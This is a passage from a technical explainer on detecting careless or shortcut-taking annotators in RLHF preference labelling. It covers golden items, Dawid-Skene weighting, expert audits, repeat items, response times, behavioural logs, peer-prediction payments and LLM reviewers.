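A mismatch also doesn't show which of the two annotators was careless. To find out, the developer has to compare each person with many others. Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff did this in *Managing the Quality of Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, for a 2011 research competition in which crowdworkers judged how well web pages answered search queries. At least five people judged each page, and there were no golden items. The researchers removed the workers whose answers looked most random compared with everyone else's, collected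 replacement labels and repeated the process. They evaluated workers separately on each of two batches, and rejected the worker in 281 of the 543 evaluations.

Their method for finding random clickers used a relevance scale instead of a yes-or-no question. Honest people who disagree tend to choose neighboring points on a scale, while random clickers choose any point. A choice between two responses has no neighboring points. For data with only two labels, the researchers used average agreement instead and removed anyone who agreed with the other accepted workers less than 70% of the time. They expected this to wrongly reject more honest workers. On response pairs that split annotators 60–40, it would reject nearly everyone, since two careful annotators would agree only 52% of the time.

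### Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

A developer can collect three labels per pair and take the majority vote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF paper, found that single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels matched 77% of the time. If each label had an independent 72% chance of matching, the majority would have matched 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that the annotators tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs, either because those pairs were hard or because the annotators shared a different view.

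A majority vote counts everyone equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that gives more weight to people who seem more reliable, without requiring any known right answers. It estimates the answers, uses them to estimate each person's accuracy, and then uses those accuracies to improve the estimated answers.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all label the same 20 pairs. They all agree on nine. Ana disagrees with the other two on one pair, and Ben and Cara each do so on five. If the majority is right each time, Ana's accuracy is 19 out of 20, or 95%, and Ben's and Cara's are both 75%.

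The method now looks again at the pair on which Ana chose response A and the other two chose B. If A is really better, Ana is right and the others are both wrong. If B is better, the reverse is true. Assuming that both answers were equally likely at the start, the calculation is

```
A is better: 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.059
B is better: 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.028

P(A is better) = 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.028) = 68%
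```

Ana therefore outweighs the other two. The method updates the probabilities for all 20 pairs in this way, then re-estimates the accuracies as 96% for Ana and 71% for the others. In the next round, the chance that Ana was right about the disputed pair rises to 78%. The method repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

The full method, described in *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022), estimates how often each annotator gives each label for each possible true answer. If the labels record screen position, this exposes an annotator who always picks the response on the left, because that person gives the same label whichever response is better.

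*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the method's error rate is exponentially small under its assumptions. It also compares the method with majority voting and finds both advantages and pitfalls. Two of those assumptions are doubtful for preference data. One is that every item has a true answer, which close pairs lack, and the other is that people make mistakes independently.

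A developer can anchor the estimates with answers it already trusts. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two language models' labels this way, starting from 400 human labels. Trusted answers matter especially with only two labelers, because counting their disagreements doesn't show which one is usually wrong. Golden items could serve the same purpose for human annotators, although the weights would then reflect how well people do on clear pairs.

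### Expert audit

In an expert audit, a senior annotator or specialist labels a random sample of an annotator's finished items, and the developer counts how often the two agree. Annotators can't take extra care over the audited items, because nobody chooses them until the work is done. But the developer can use each expert label to check only the people who labeled that item, whereas the same golden item can be given to every annotator.

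Liu and colleagues worked out in 2025 how many items an audit needs. Let p be the share of careful annotators who prefer response A, and p_e the chance that the expert does. For each pair, they define

```
c = 4 × (p - 1/2) × (p_e - 1/2)
```

This c is different from the certainty measure used to find golden items. It is close to 1 when the pair is clear to both the annotator and the expert, and 0 when it is an even split for either of them. If c̄ is the average of c over the audited pairs, then

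```
agreement = 1/2 + c̄ × η / 2
```

The table shows how many audited items it takes to distinguish an annotator who is always careful from one who guesses on a fifth of the items, again with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the one who guesses.

| Average clarity c̄ | Agreement if η = 1 | Agreement if η = 0.8 | Audited items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 86% | about 52 |
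| 0.5 | 75% | 70% | about 480 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 58% | about 3,700 |

An average of 0.9 corresponds to pairs on which about 97% of careful annotators and experts choose the same response, and an average of 0.2 corresponds to about 72%. At an average of 0.2, an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week would take more than three weeks to produce enough items to audit, and the expert would have to label all of them.

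For three real preference datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), Liu and colleagues estimate that an audit needs 100 to 500 items per annotator to keep errors reasonably low. This is a best case, because it assumes the auditor knows exactly what share of people prefers each response, while a real expert knows only their own opinion. A fourth dataset, Skywork, needed far fewer items because most of its pairs have a clearly preferred response.

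Auditing even a few hundred items per annotator per week would usually cost too much. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to label the data directly, and would then need a way to assess the experts. Auditing only the clear pairs would reduce the number to about 50, but would miss the same things a golden set misses.

An expert audit can also rank careful annotators below careless ones when experts notice errors that the annotators miss. Suppose 95% of pharmacists prefer the correct answer about combining two medicines, but only 30% of careful laypeople do, because the wrong answer reads better. A careful layperson would then agree with a pharmacist 32% of the time, while someone clicking at random would agree 50% of the time. The audit would correctly show that laypeople shouldn't label these pairs, but it would be a mistake to infer that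 the random clicker tried harder.

Experts are still most useful on items like these, because a pharmacist can point to the error and explain it.

### Reading the annotator's reasons

When two responses are close in quality, a reviewer can't mark the annotator's label wrong, but can use a written reason to check whether the annotator read the responses. This takes a lot of work, because the annotator has to write the reason and the reviewer has to read both responses to judge it.

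*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 preference pairs that NVIDIA released with annotators' reasons for their choices. Annotators explained each choice in one or two sentences of 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models.

Suppose an annotator chooses the looser of two poems about a goldfish and writes that it is "clearer and more engaging". That reason could apply to many other pairs. If the annotator instead writes that the poem makes the fish's short memory the source of its optimism, while the other poem could be about any cheerful pet, a reviewer can see that they read both. The reviewer may prefer the other poem and still accept that the annotator chose carefully.

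Annotators' reasons can also expose misunderstandings. If an annotator defends an offensive story ending because it is cheerful, a reviewer can see at once which instruction they missed, whereas golden items reveal this only through a pattern of errors.

A developer could measure this by showing a reviewer one reason and four pairs from the same project, then asking which pair the reason describes. Reviewers would be right 25% of the time on empty reasons and much more often on specific ones. They wouldn't need to agree with the annotator's choice.

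However, annotators can choose a response first and find a reason afterwards. They might pick the longer response by habit, scan it for one good detail and write about that. A chatbot can produce a specific, plausible reason for either response in seconds. Requiring written reasons therefore makes shortcuts take more effort, but a written reason doesn't prove that the annotator avoided a shortcut.

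It's also unclear how useful reasons are for training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a justification before naming the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, while a version that only named the better response scored 90.0. The gap may reflect the training method more than the quality of the reasons, but it suggests that reasons are mainly useful for review.

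### When the reviewer sees the first label

A reviewer who reads an annotator's reason usually learns which response the annotator chose. That makes it easy to approve the choice instead of judging the pair again, especially when both responses seem acceptable.

Suppose a reviewer approves half of all labels without thinking and judges the rest independently. On pairs where annotators split 60–40, the reviewer will approve a careful annotator's label 76% of the time and a coin flip 75% of the time. The high approval rate would come mostly from the reviewer's habit, so it would be poor evidence that the labels are good.

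*Learning to summarize from human feedback* offers some indirect evidence. Its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Discussion may have helped them notice errors, but it may also have led some of them to defer to the others, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

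A developer can avoid most of the problem by having reviewers record their own choice before they see the annotator's label and reason. They can then discuss any mismatch, and the developer still has two independent labels to compare.

### What developers have published

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI tested candidate annotators on how well they recognized sensitive content, ranked responses and wrote their own. It aimed for at least 75% agreement with the researchers on sensitive content and on rankings, but didn't apply this cutoff strictly. The annotators it selected agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

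The two groups may have judged different material, so this doesn't show that the screening lowered agreement. But it also isn't evidence that selecting people who agree with the researchers makes them agree with each other.

NVIDIA's datasets show how practice has changed since then. Annotators for *HelpSteer* (2023) took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. One person rated each response in the dataset. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) required at least three annotators per response and added two more if the first three disagreed strongly. At least two people then reviewed each annotation. The data company also removed the work of annotators whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others.

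The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Their version penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. For helpfulness ratings, kappa rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and these checks. It reached 0.791 once the researchers dropped the responses on which people still disagreed strongly. By then, they and the data company had discarded about half of all the annotations.

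For the 2024 preference labels, annotators chose on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. Kappa for the raw labels was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose labels averaged out to no preference raised it to 0.878.

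The 2025 dataset used the same filtering approach, with three to five annotators per pair, and reached 0.890. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on it. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming questions.

These high figures describe the labels that remain after filtering, so they are weaker evidence of how carefully people worked. If five people chose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement. A scale with more options weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

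Studies that keep all the labels find much lower agreement. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had five people compare images by visual appeal. At least four of them agreed on 65.6% of the pairs. When the researchers inferred preferences from separate ratings of the same images, the figure fell to 52.7%. Direct comparison seems to increase agreement, but people still split 3–2 or worse on about a third of the pairs.

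### Honest disagreement and shared shortcuts

A developer who treats disagreement as error may remove annotators for having a different opinion. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators preferred different responses in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% of those in MultiPref. There were strong preferences on both sides in 15% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 11% in MultiPref.

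The researchers read samples drawn from all the disputed pairs and looked for likely causes of the disagreement. Length was a factor in about 40% of them. Others involved formatting, personal taste or a prompt that people could reasonably interpret in two ways. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described what a server does, while the other was written as if by the server. Errors in the responses were a factor in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

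Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. This seems plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators. If two annotators clicked at random and disagreed about a long and a short response, a reader might still attribute the disagreement to length. Some disagreement that looks like a difference in preference could therefore come from careless work.

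Removing disputed pairs also discards much of the information reward models should learn from about which preferences are strong and which are nearly even. Keeping the pairs isn't always enough, though. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted almost as strong a preference on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every individual label. Filtering may not improve the model either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a 2020 project in which leaving out low-confidence samples generally didn't help.

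The opposite problem, a shortcut that several annotators share, is harder to detect because they agree with each other, and every method based on agreement counts this in their favor. Suppose two annotators always pick the longer response and a third compares the content, choosing the shorter response on 40 of 100 pairs. The first two agree every time and win every majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method would start by rating them 100% accurate and the third 60%, and nothing in the labels would correct this.

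Annotators can fall into the same habit without planning it together, because length is easy to see and people who work for the same company receive the same training. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI mostly gave firm judgments, while those from Translated, a translation company, mostly chose options near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgments. They also note that Translated's prompts may have been easier, which could have made the responses more alike.

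Testing the finished model on people from the same pool as the annotators won't reveal a shortcut they share, because they will tend to like what the model has learned. Ziegler and colleagues called such evaluation "perilous" for this reason. OpenAI's 2022 project trained reward models on four groups of annotators and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the training groups. Most of what the models had learned therefore applied to other annotators, but it could have included habits that all five groups shared.

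### Paying annotators for informative agreement

Economists have tried to design payments that reward people for agreeing, but not for agreeing without doing the work. These schemes, called peer prediction, pay each person according to how their answers compare with other people's. They are meant to make honest, careful work the best choice for someone who expects everyone else to do the same.

The simplest scheme pays $1 whenever two annotators match. Everyone could then earn the full amount by always picking the first response. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes a scheme that prevents this by subtracting the agreement that each person's overall habits would predict. Two annotators who always pick the first response match 100% of the time, but their habits predict a 100% match, so they earn nothing.

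The table shows the results of this scheme for preference pairs if each match is worth $1 and the software randomizes the order of the responses.

| What everyone does | Actual matches | Expected matches | Average pay per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Judges 95–5 pairs carefully | 90.5% | 50% | $0.405 |
| Judges 60–40 pairs carefully | 52% | 50% | $0.02 |
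| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 50% | $0.50 |

The scheme defeats random clicking and any rule based on position, but it rewards choosing by length the most. The longer response is on the left about half the time, so annotators who use this shortcut pick each side about equally often. Their perfect agreement carries information about the responses' length instead of their quality.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In their model, each person can report a careful judgment, which takes effort, or an easy signal such as length or formatting, which takes none. Payment depends only on the reports, and the scheme's designer doesn't know in advance how either signal behaves. For any such scheme, there are situations in which everyone would be better off reporting the easy signal than working carefully. Annotators may not always do so. In the experiments the paper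 cites, some groups reported honestly and others settled on uninformative answers.

Their alternative is simpler. The company checks a random share of the answers against a trusted expert and pays for agreement on those. It pays a fixed amount for all the rest, whatever other annotators said. Careful work is worthwhile once the share of checked items reaches

```
share checked = cost of care / extra pay from care on a checked item
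```

Suppose careful labeling takes effort worth 10 cents per pair to an annotator, and the company pays $1 for each checked label that matches the expert's. If careful labels match 90% of the time and always picking the longer response matches 60% of the time, care earns an extra 30 cents on average per checked pair. The company must then check at least a third of the pairs to make care worthwhile. If it pays $2 per match, it needs to check only a sixth.

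Gao and colleagues prove that, for the schemes they examined, a company that also uses peer prediction for the unchecked items needs at least as many expert checks as one that relies on expert checks alone. When everyone else follows the shortcut, peer prediction rewards an annotator for following it too, and the expert checks have to overcome that extra incentive. The comparison assumes that rewards cost nothing, as with grades or points. A company paying money would also have to consider what the rewards cost.

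The result also assumes that careful judgment predicts the expert's answer better than the low-effort signal does. This assumption can fail on close pairs. If most careful people, including experts, prefer the longer response, someone who always picks it will match the expert more often than a careful annotator does. Paying annotators for agreeing with the expert would then reward always picking the longer response, no matter how often the company checked.

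### Using a model as the second reviewer

A language model can review every label without fatigue and for much less than a person would charge, but its judgments have their own biases. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which developers had used to label some earlier datasets, tends to favor its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. If one response in a pair comes from such a model, a mismatch with the human label may reflect that bias.

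The order of the responses can also affect judgments. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, people chose the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found a position bias of 25% to 75% in models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Newer models may do better, and a developer can reduce the problem by asking the model twice, with the order reversed the second time, and ignoring verdicts that change.

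Reversing the order doesn't help when people honestly disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently named a winner even on pairs where people disagreed. If careful people split evenly on a pair and the model always picks response A, it will contradict half of their labels. A developer who treated those contradictions as errors would train annotators to predict the model's choices.

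Some annotators already submit a chatbot's choices as their own, and ranking annotators by their agreement with a reviewing model may put these people first. If careful annotators agree with the model on 70% of close pairs, someone who copies its answers might agree on nearly all of them. Reviewing with a different model would help only if the two models made different choices, and models trained on similar data may not.

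A model is more useful as a reviewer when people can check what it finds. A developer could ask it to look for factual errors or unfollowed instructions that the annotator may have missed, rather than ask which response is better. A person could then verify the error before anyone changes the label or lowers the annotator's score. This would let experts review more items that have a right answer in the same amount of time, but it would not help when both responses are sound, because there would be no errors to find.

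## Tracking an annotator's behaviour over time

Golden items and cross-review compare an annotator's label with someone else's answer. A developer can also show an annotator the same pair twice to see whether the two labels match, and can keep an engagement record of how the annotator works over weeks. Neither check needs an answer key, so a developer can use both on close pairs.

### Repeat items

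A repeat item is one that the annotator has already labeled and sees again later, mixed in with new work. Liu and colleagues propose it as an alternative to expert audits. In their model, the chance that the two labels match is

```
match rate = 1/2 + η × (1 - δ) / 2
```

Here η is the commitment rate, and δ is the share of items on which even someone who reads both responses properly is so undecided that their second choice is a coin flip. If δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches on 95% of repeats and one with η = 0.8 matches on 86%. Distinguishing the two takes about 52 repeats, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the less careful one. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, those repeats add about 5% to the cost of one week's labels, and no expert has to read them.

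The result depends heavily on δ, and the evidence about its size is mixed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Every repeat rating, made after a substantial delay and with the responses in reverse order, was within one point of the original. This is a lenient test because two ratings chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time.

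*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested preferences directly by having ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They favored the same response in only 68% of them. Choices they had first marked as "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when testing models. If these people were careful both times, the 68% figure implies a δ of about 0.64. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and the scale included an "about the same" option that Liu and colleagues' model doesn't have.

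| Careful person's inconsistency δ | Match rate if η = 1 | Match rate if η = 0.8 | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 86% | about 52 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 78% | about 180 |
| 0.64 | 68% | 64% | about 1,060 |

In the last row, the annotator would have to repeat more than a week's work. That is still fewer items than an expert audit of very close pairs would need, but the advantage is much smaller than at δ = 0.1.

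The formula also assumes that an annotator who is careful with an item the first time will be careful with it the second time. If care varies independently between the two showings, the annotator with η = 0.8 gives the same answer on 79% of repeats instead of 86%. The formula would then give an estimate of 0.64 for η.

### Inconsistent annotators who aren't careless

Some people contradict themselves because they have no firm opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange with a chatbot at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and attributed only four to confusion or careless reading. In 25 cases, the exchange contained little that people would have a preference about. In 14 others, people could reasonably judge the response in more than one way. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a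 good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Some of those 39 cases could still be due to carelessness.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also change which opinions the data contains. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, those who were more consistent across similar prompts gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. The scale may explain part of this difference, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers don't know whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

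### Why a shortcut rule gets a perfect score

Because the lengths don't change, an annotator who always picks the longer response will match on 100% of repeats, more than the careful annotator's 95%. With δ = 0.1, the formula would give this person an impossible commitment rate of 1.11. Liu and colleagues model carelessness as coin flipping, and plain repeats detect little carelessness of any other kind. Annotators who remember their first answer can also match without judging anything.

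Perfect consistency on close pairs can be a warning sign. If careful annotators repeat their earlier choice on 68% of such pairs, one of them would repeat all 20 out of 20 about once in 2,200 tests. Someone who always picks the longer response would get a perfect score every time. But a careful annotator with strong, settled tastes might too, so a perfect score is a reason to look more closely, not proof of a shortcut.

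### Repeats with something changed

A developer can learn more by changing something in the pair before showing it again. The table shows how different annotators would respond to a close pair after each of three changes, made one at a time.

| How the annotator chooses | Order swapped | Lengths reversed, content kept | Serious error added to the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the content | Usually keeps their choice | Usually keeps it | Usually switches |
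| Clicks at random | Keeps it half the time | Keeps it half the time | Switches half the time |
| Always picks the left response | Switches | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Always picks the longer response | Keeps it | Switches | Keeps it |
| Rejects errors, otherwise picks the longer response | Keeps it | Switches | Switches |
| Submits a chatbot's choice | Usually keeps it | Usually keeps it | Usually switches |

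Swapping the order of the two responses takes no extra work and catches people who choose by screen position. Adding a serious error to the response an annotator preferred gives the developer an expected answer for a pair that had none. For example, an annotator who preferred one of two goldfish poems as a matter of taste should usually switch to the other if the second half of the preferred poem is replaced with a recipe. Like any planted error, this only works if careful readers would notice it.

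An annotator who checks for errors and then chooses the longer response can pass golden items designed to catch shortcuts. Repeating a comparison with the response lengths reversed catches this habit. To make such a repeat, the developer cuts repetition from the longer response and expands the shorter one without adding information. It is difficult to change only the length, because rewriting can also change the tone or remove a detail someone liked.

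Careful people will sometimes switch after such a change, so the developer needs to know how often. Ghafouri and colleagues found that even rewording can have a large effect. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

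Suppose careful annotators keep their choice on 70% of length-reversed repeats. Someone who picks the longer response on 30% of items and judges the rest carefully would keep their choice on 49%. Distinguishing the two would take about 31 length-reversed repeats, with the same error rates as before. But an annotator who honestly values fuller answers would also switch often, and the test can't distinguish that preference from a habit of picking the longer response without reading.

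The chatbot in the last row responds to all three changes as a careful person would. Altered repeats test whether an annotator's choices follow the content, and a chatbot's choices can follow it too.

### Time per item

Annotation software can record how long an annotator spends on each item. No one can read a pair totalling 600 words in ten seconds, so an annotator who regularly submits labels that quickly isn't reading everything. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project that collected people's judgments about what AI systems should keep private, used annotation time to remove clearly rushed work.

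Less extreme cases are harder to judge. *DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a crowdsourcing tool that flags anyone whose time is at least two standard deviations from the other workers' average. If the average is 60 seconds and the standard deviation is 40, the lower limit is minus 20 seconds, so the tool would never flag anyone for being too fast. A spread this wide is common when a few people take long breaks. Comparing each annotator's time with the usual time for the same pair would work better, because it accounts for the pair's length and difficulty.

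The recorded time may also differ from the time spent working. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, found that Amazon Mechanical Turk's recorded time was off by an average of 21 seconds on a task that took about 73 seconds. Workers often accepted several tasks at once and left some open while they finished others.

### When a fast answer means an easy choice

Research on preference learning gives another reason to be careful with time. Psychologists have long found that people choose faster when they have a strong preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold a in favor of one option. If r is the gap between the two responses' scores, then

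```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-2 × a × r))
average decision time = a × tanh(a × r) / r
```

If a = 1, the formulas give these decision times:

| How the person's choices would split | Decision time relative to an even split |
|---|---|
| 50–50 | 100% |
| 73–27 | 92% |
| 95–5 | 61% |
| 99–1 | 43% |

A careful annotator can therefore be more than twice as fast on a very clear pair as on an even one. But a careless annotator, who needs only half as much evidence before answering (a = 0.5), is also fast, and would get the 95–5 pair right 81% of the time in about a third of the careful annotator's decision time. Without knowing how hard the pair was, a developer can't tell whether a fast answer reflects a clear preference or a low threshold.

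In theory, the developer could check whether an annotator slows down on close pairs. A careful person should, while someone who only compares lengths has no reason to. However, the formula excludes reading time, which Sawarni and colleagues note may depend on the text. If reading takes two minutes and deciding takes between four and ten seconds, ordinary variation in reading speed will hide the difference in deciding time. Their experiments used simulated data and preferences between images, which people take in much faster than text.

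*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found that response times add useful information to people's choices, particularly when preferences are strong. For long responses, however, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found in *ResponseRank* that response time wasn't a useful signal of how strong a preference was. They trained reward models on MultiPref, the dataset of individual labels from 227 crowdworkers. They compared response times only within the same annotator's work, so that slow readers wouldn't distort the result, and grouped the pairs by length. Agreement between annotators was a much better signal, and using it raised the reward model's score on a standard test by 3 percentage points over ordinary training.

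Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were uninformative because annotators also had to answer several other questions about each pair. A simpler task might give clearer results, but until someone shows that it does, developers have little basis for judging how carefully an annotator worked from moderate differences in time.

### Clicks, scrolling and reading

A developer can log what an annotator does during a task as well as how long it takes. Rzeszotarski and Kittur recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling, mouse movement and switches to other windows in a log they called a task fingerprint. They then trained simple models to predict the quality of the work from this log alone.

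| Task | What the model predicted | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the nouns in a word list | Whether the worker scored at least 80% | Right 83.2% of the time | 62.7% if it always predicted a pass |
| Tagging images | Whether the worker cheated | Right 93.0% of the time | 85.1% if it always predicted no cheating |
| Answering questions about a passage | Number of right answers | Correlation of 0.26 | 1 would be perfect |

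The log explained only about 7% of the variation in scores on the reading task, which is the closest to preference annotation. That makes sense, because reading and thinking involve little of the clicking and scrolling that make up most of the work of ticking boxes in a list.

The higher figures may also be inflated. Only 21 people produced the 185 submissions in the noun task, so the model was probably tested on people whose other work was in its training data. When the researchers added each worker's identity as an input, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.33 to 0.89. A worker's past accuracy was far more informative than their mouse movements. *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018) later applied behaviour-based prediction to people judging search results, and used the predictions when combining their labels.

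de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 people read preference pairs. They blurred the text so that participants had to move the mouse over each part to read it, and had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs. Participants often stopped before the end of a response, and skipped more words in the response they went on to reject (about 22, against 16 in the one they chose). They went back to an earlier part of the text in 54% of trials, most often to the response they ended up choosing.

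Annotators who skipped more text didn't disagree with others more often. Pairs who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, compared with 57% for pairs who disagreed. Those who disagreed had read slightly more slowly and were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as indecision. A developer who rewarded slow reading and repeated comparison would therefore favor behavior associated with disagreement, perhaps because that behavior and disagreement are both more common when the two responses are close in quality.

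This doesn't show that skipping is harmless. Two people who stop halfway may agree because they noticed the same surface features, and both would miss an error in the last paragraph. The researchers suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of responses. They also note that low coverage can result from either careless reading or an obvious choice, and that moving a mouse over blurred text isn't normal reading. Some participants complained that using the mouse this way slowed them down.

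### Signs of chatbot use

Logs of window switches may not reliably identify annotators who use chatbots. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested this method on people answering open-ended survey questions, flagging everyone who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This rule classified 79.9% of respondents correctly, but the figure was high largely because most respondents weren't suspected of using a chatbot. The rule missed many of those who were suspected and flagged many who weren't.

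Suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with just over six for everyone else, although chance could explain the difference. The researchers also couldn't be certain who had used a chatbot. A developer who looks only for rushed work could miss these users.

In preference annotation, switching windows can be a sign of careful work. An annotator who looks up whether two medicines are safe to combine has to leave the page, just like one who pastes the question into a chatbot. An annotator who uses a chatbot on their phone doesn't have to switch windows.

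### Changes over a shift or a month

A developer can also compare an annotator's current work with their earlier work, for example by tracking time per item, match rates and golden scores for each hour of a shift or each week of a project. If an annotator gets faster while their golden score holds steady, they may have learned the task, or they may have found a rule that gives the right answers on golden items. Length-reversed repeats could help distinguish the two.

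*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured change by comparing the labels each person gave the same texts before and after their main work. It also tracked the time between submissions, ignoring gaps under one minute or over 20 minutes because these could be skipped texts or breaks.

An annotator's labels can change without their work getting worse. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier scores at only 0.58 and 0.42, but the two sets of new scores correlated with each other at 0.68. Random carelessness would have lowered all three figures. It seems more likely that both annotators had changed their idea of the task in a similar way.

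A developer could distinguish changing standards from carelessness by repeating some items after a day and others after a month. Someone who clicks at random would match their earlier labels equally rarely at both intervals. An annotator whose standards had changed would usually match them after a day but less often after a month. The developer could then check whether the new standard fits the instructions better than the old one.

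Annotators' written reasons can be tracked in the same way. A reviewer learns little from one vague reason, but an annotator who has described 140 of their last 200 choices as "clearer and more engaging" probably isn't writing about the responses. *PrivacyAlign* used a language model to score how specific each reason was, and a person reviewed annotators with many low scores before the project removed any of them. These checks catch annotators who repeat themselves, but not those who have a chatbot write their reasons.

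### Predicting choices from surface features

A developer can also test how well surface features predict what an annotator chooses. *DialCrowd 2.0* includes the simplest version, a check for annotators who always give the same answer. A more useful version fits a small statistical model to some of an annotator's labels, using only features such as difference in length, formatting and screen position, and then predicts the rest.

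This test works best on close pairs, because on clear pairs the more polished response is usually the better one. Suppose careful annotators choose the more polished response in 60% of close pairs. A model that uses only polish will then predict their choices correctly about 60% of the time. It will be right every time for an annotator who always picks the more polished response, and 72% of the time for one who does so on 30% of items and judges the rest carefully. With 700 close pairs a week, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so one week of data would show the 12-point difference.

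The method needs no repeats, experts or answer keys, and it can be used on labels that golden items can't check. It would also catch an annotator who rejects errors and then picks the longer response. However, annotators should be compared only on similar pairs. If one person's pairs come from a new model whose longer answers really are better, that person's choices will be easier to predict from length.

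High predictability can also reflect a real preference for detailed, well-formatted answers, so the developer could ask such an annotator to explain a few choices. The model can only detect shortcuts based on features it includes, and an annotator can become less predictable by occasionally clicking at random.

### The costs of monitoring

Some data companies monitor their contractors' computers. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company's contractors must install time-tracking software so it can check that they aren't cutting corners (Tangermann, 2026, *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*).

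Screenshots could show whether a contractor had a chatbot open, but they could also capture private messages or medical records. Logging within the annotation page is less intrusive, though Rzeszotarski and Kittur warn that even this can send sensitive information without the worker noticing. In their study, workers pressed a button to upload their own logs. In the noun task, 15 of the 200 submissions lacked usable logs because of the workers' browsers, so a missing log isn't evidence of cheating.

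Behavioural measures can also penalize people who work well but unusually. An experienced pharmacist may spot a dangerous answer in seconds. An annotator who uses a screen reader may hardly move the mouse, one who dictates will press few keys, and one with dyslexia may need twice the usual time. A model trained on typical workers may flag all of these people as suspicious.

If carelessness is uncommon, many of the people flagged will be careful, as with a strict pass mark. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators are careless. A flag that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others will pick out 80 careless people and 135 careful ones. Such a flag is a reasonable way to choose whose work to check next, but a poor basis for dismissing anyone.

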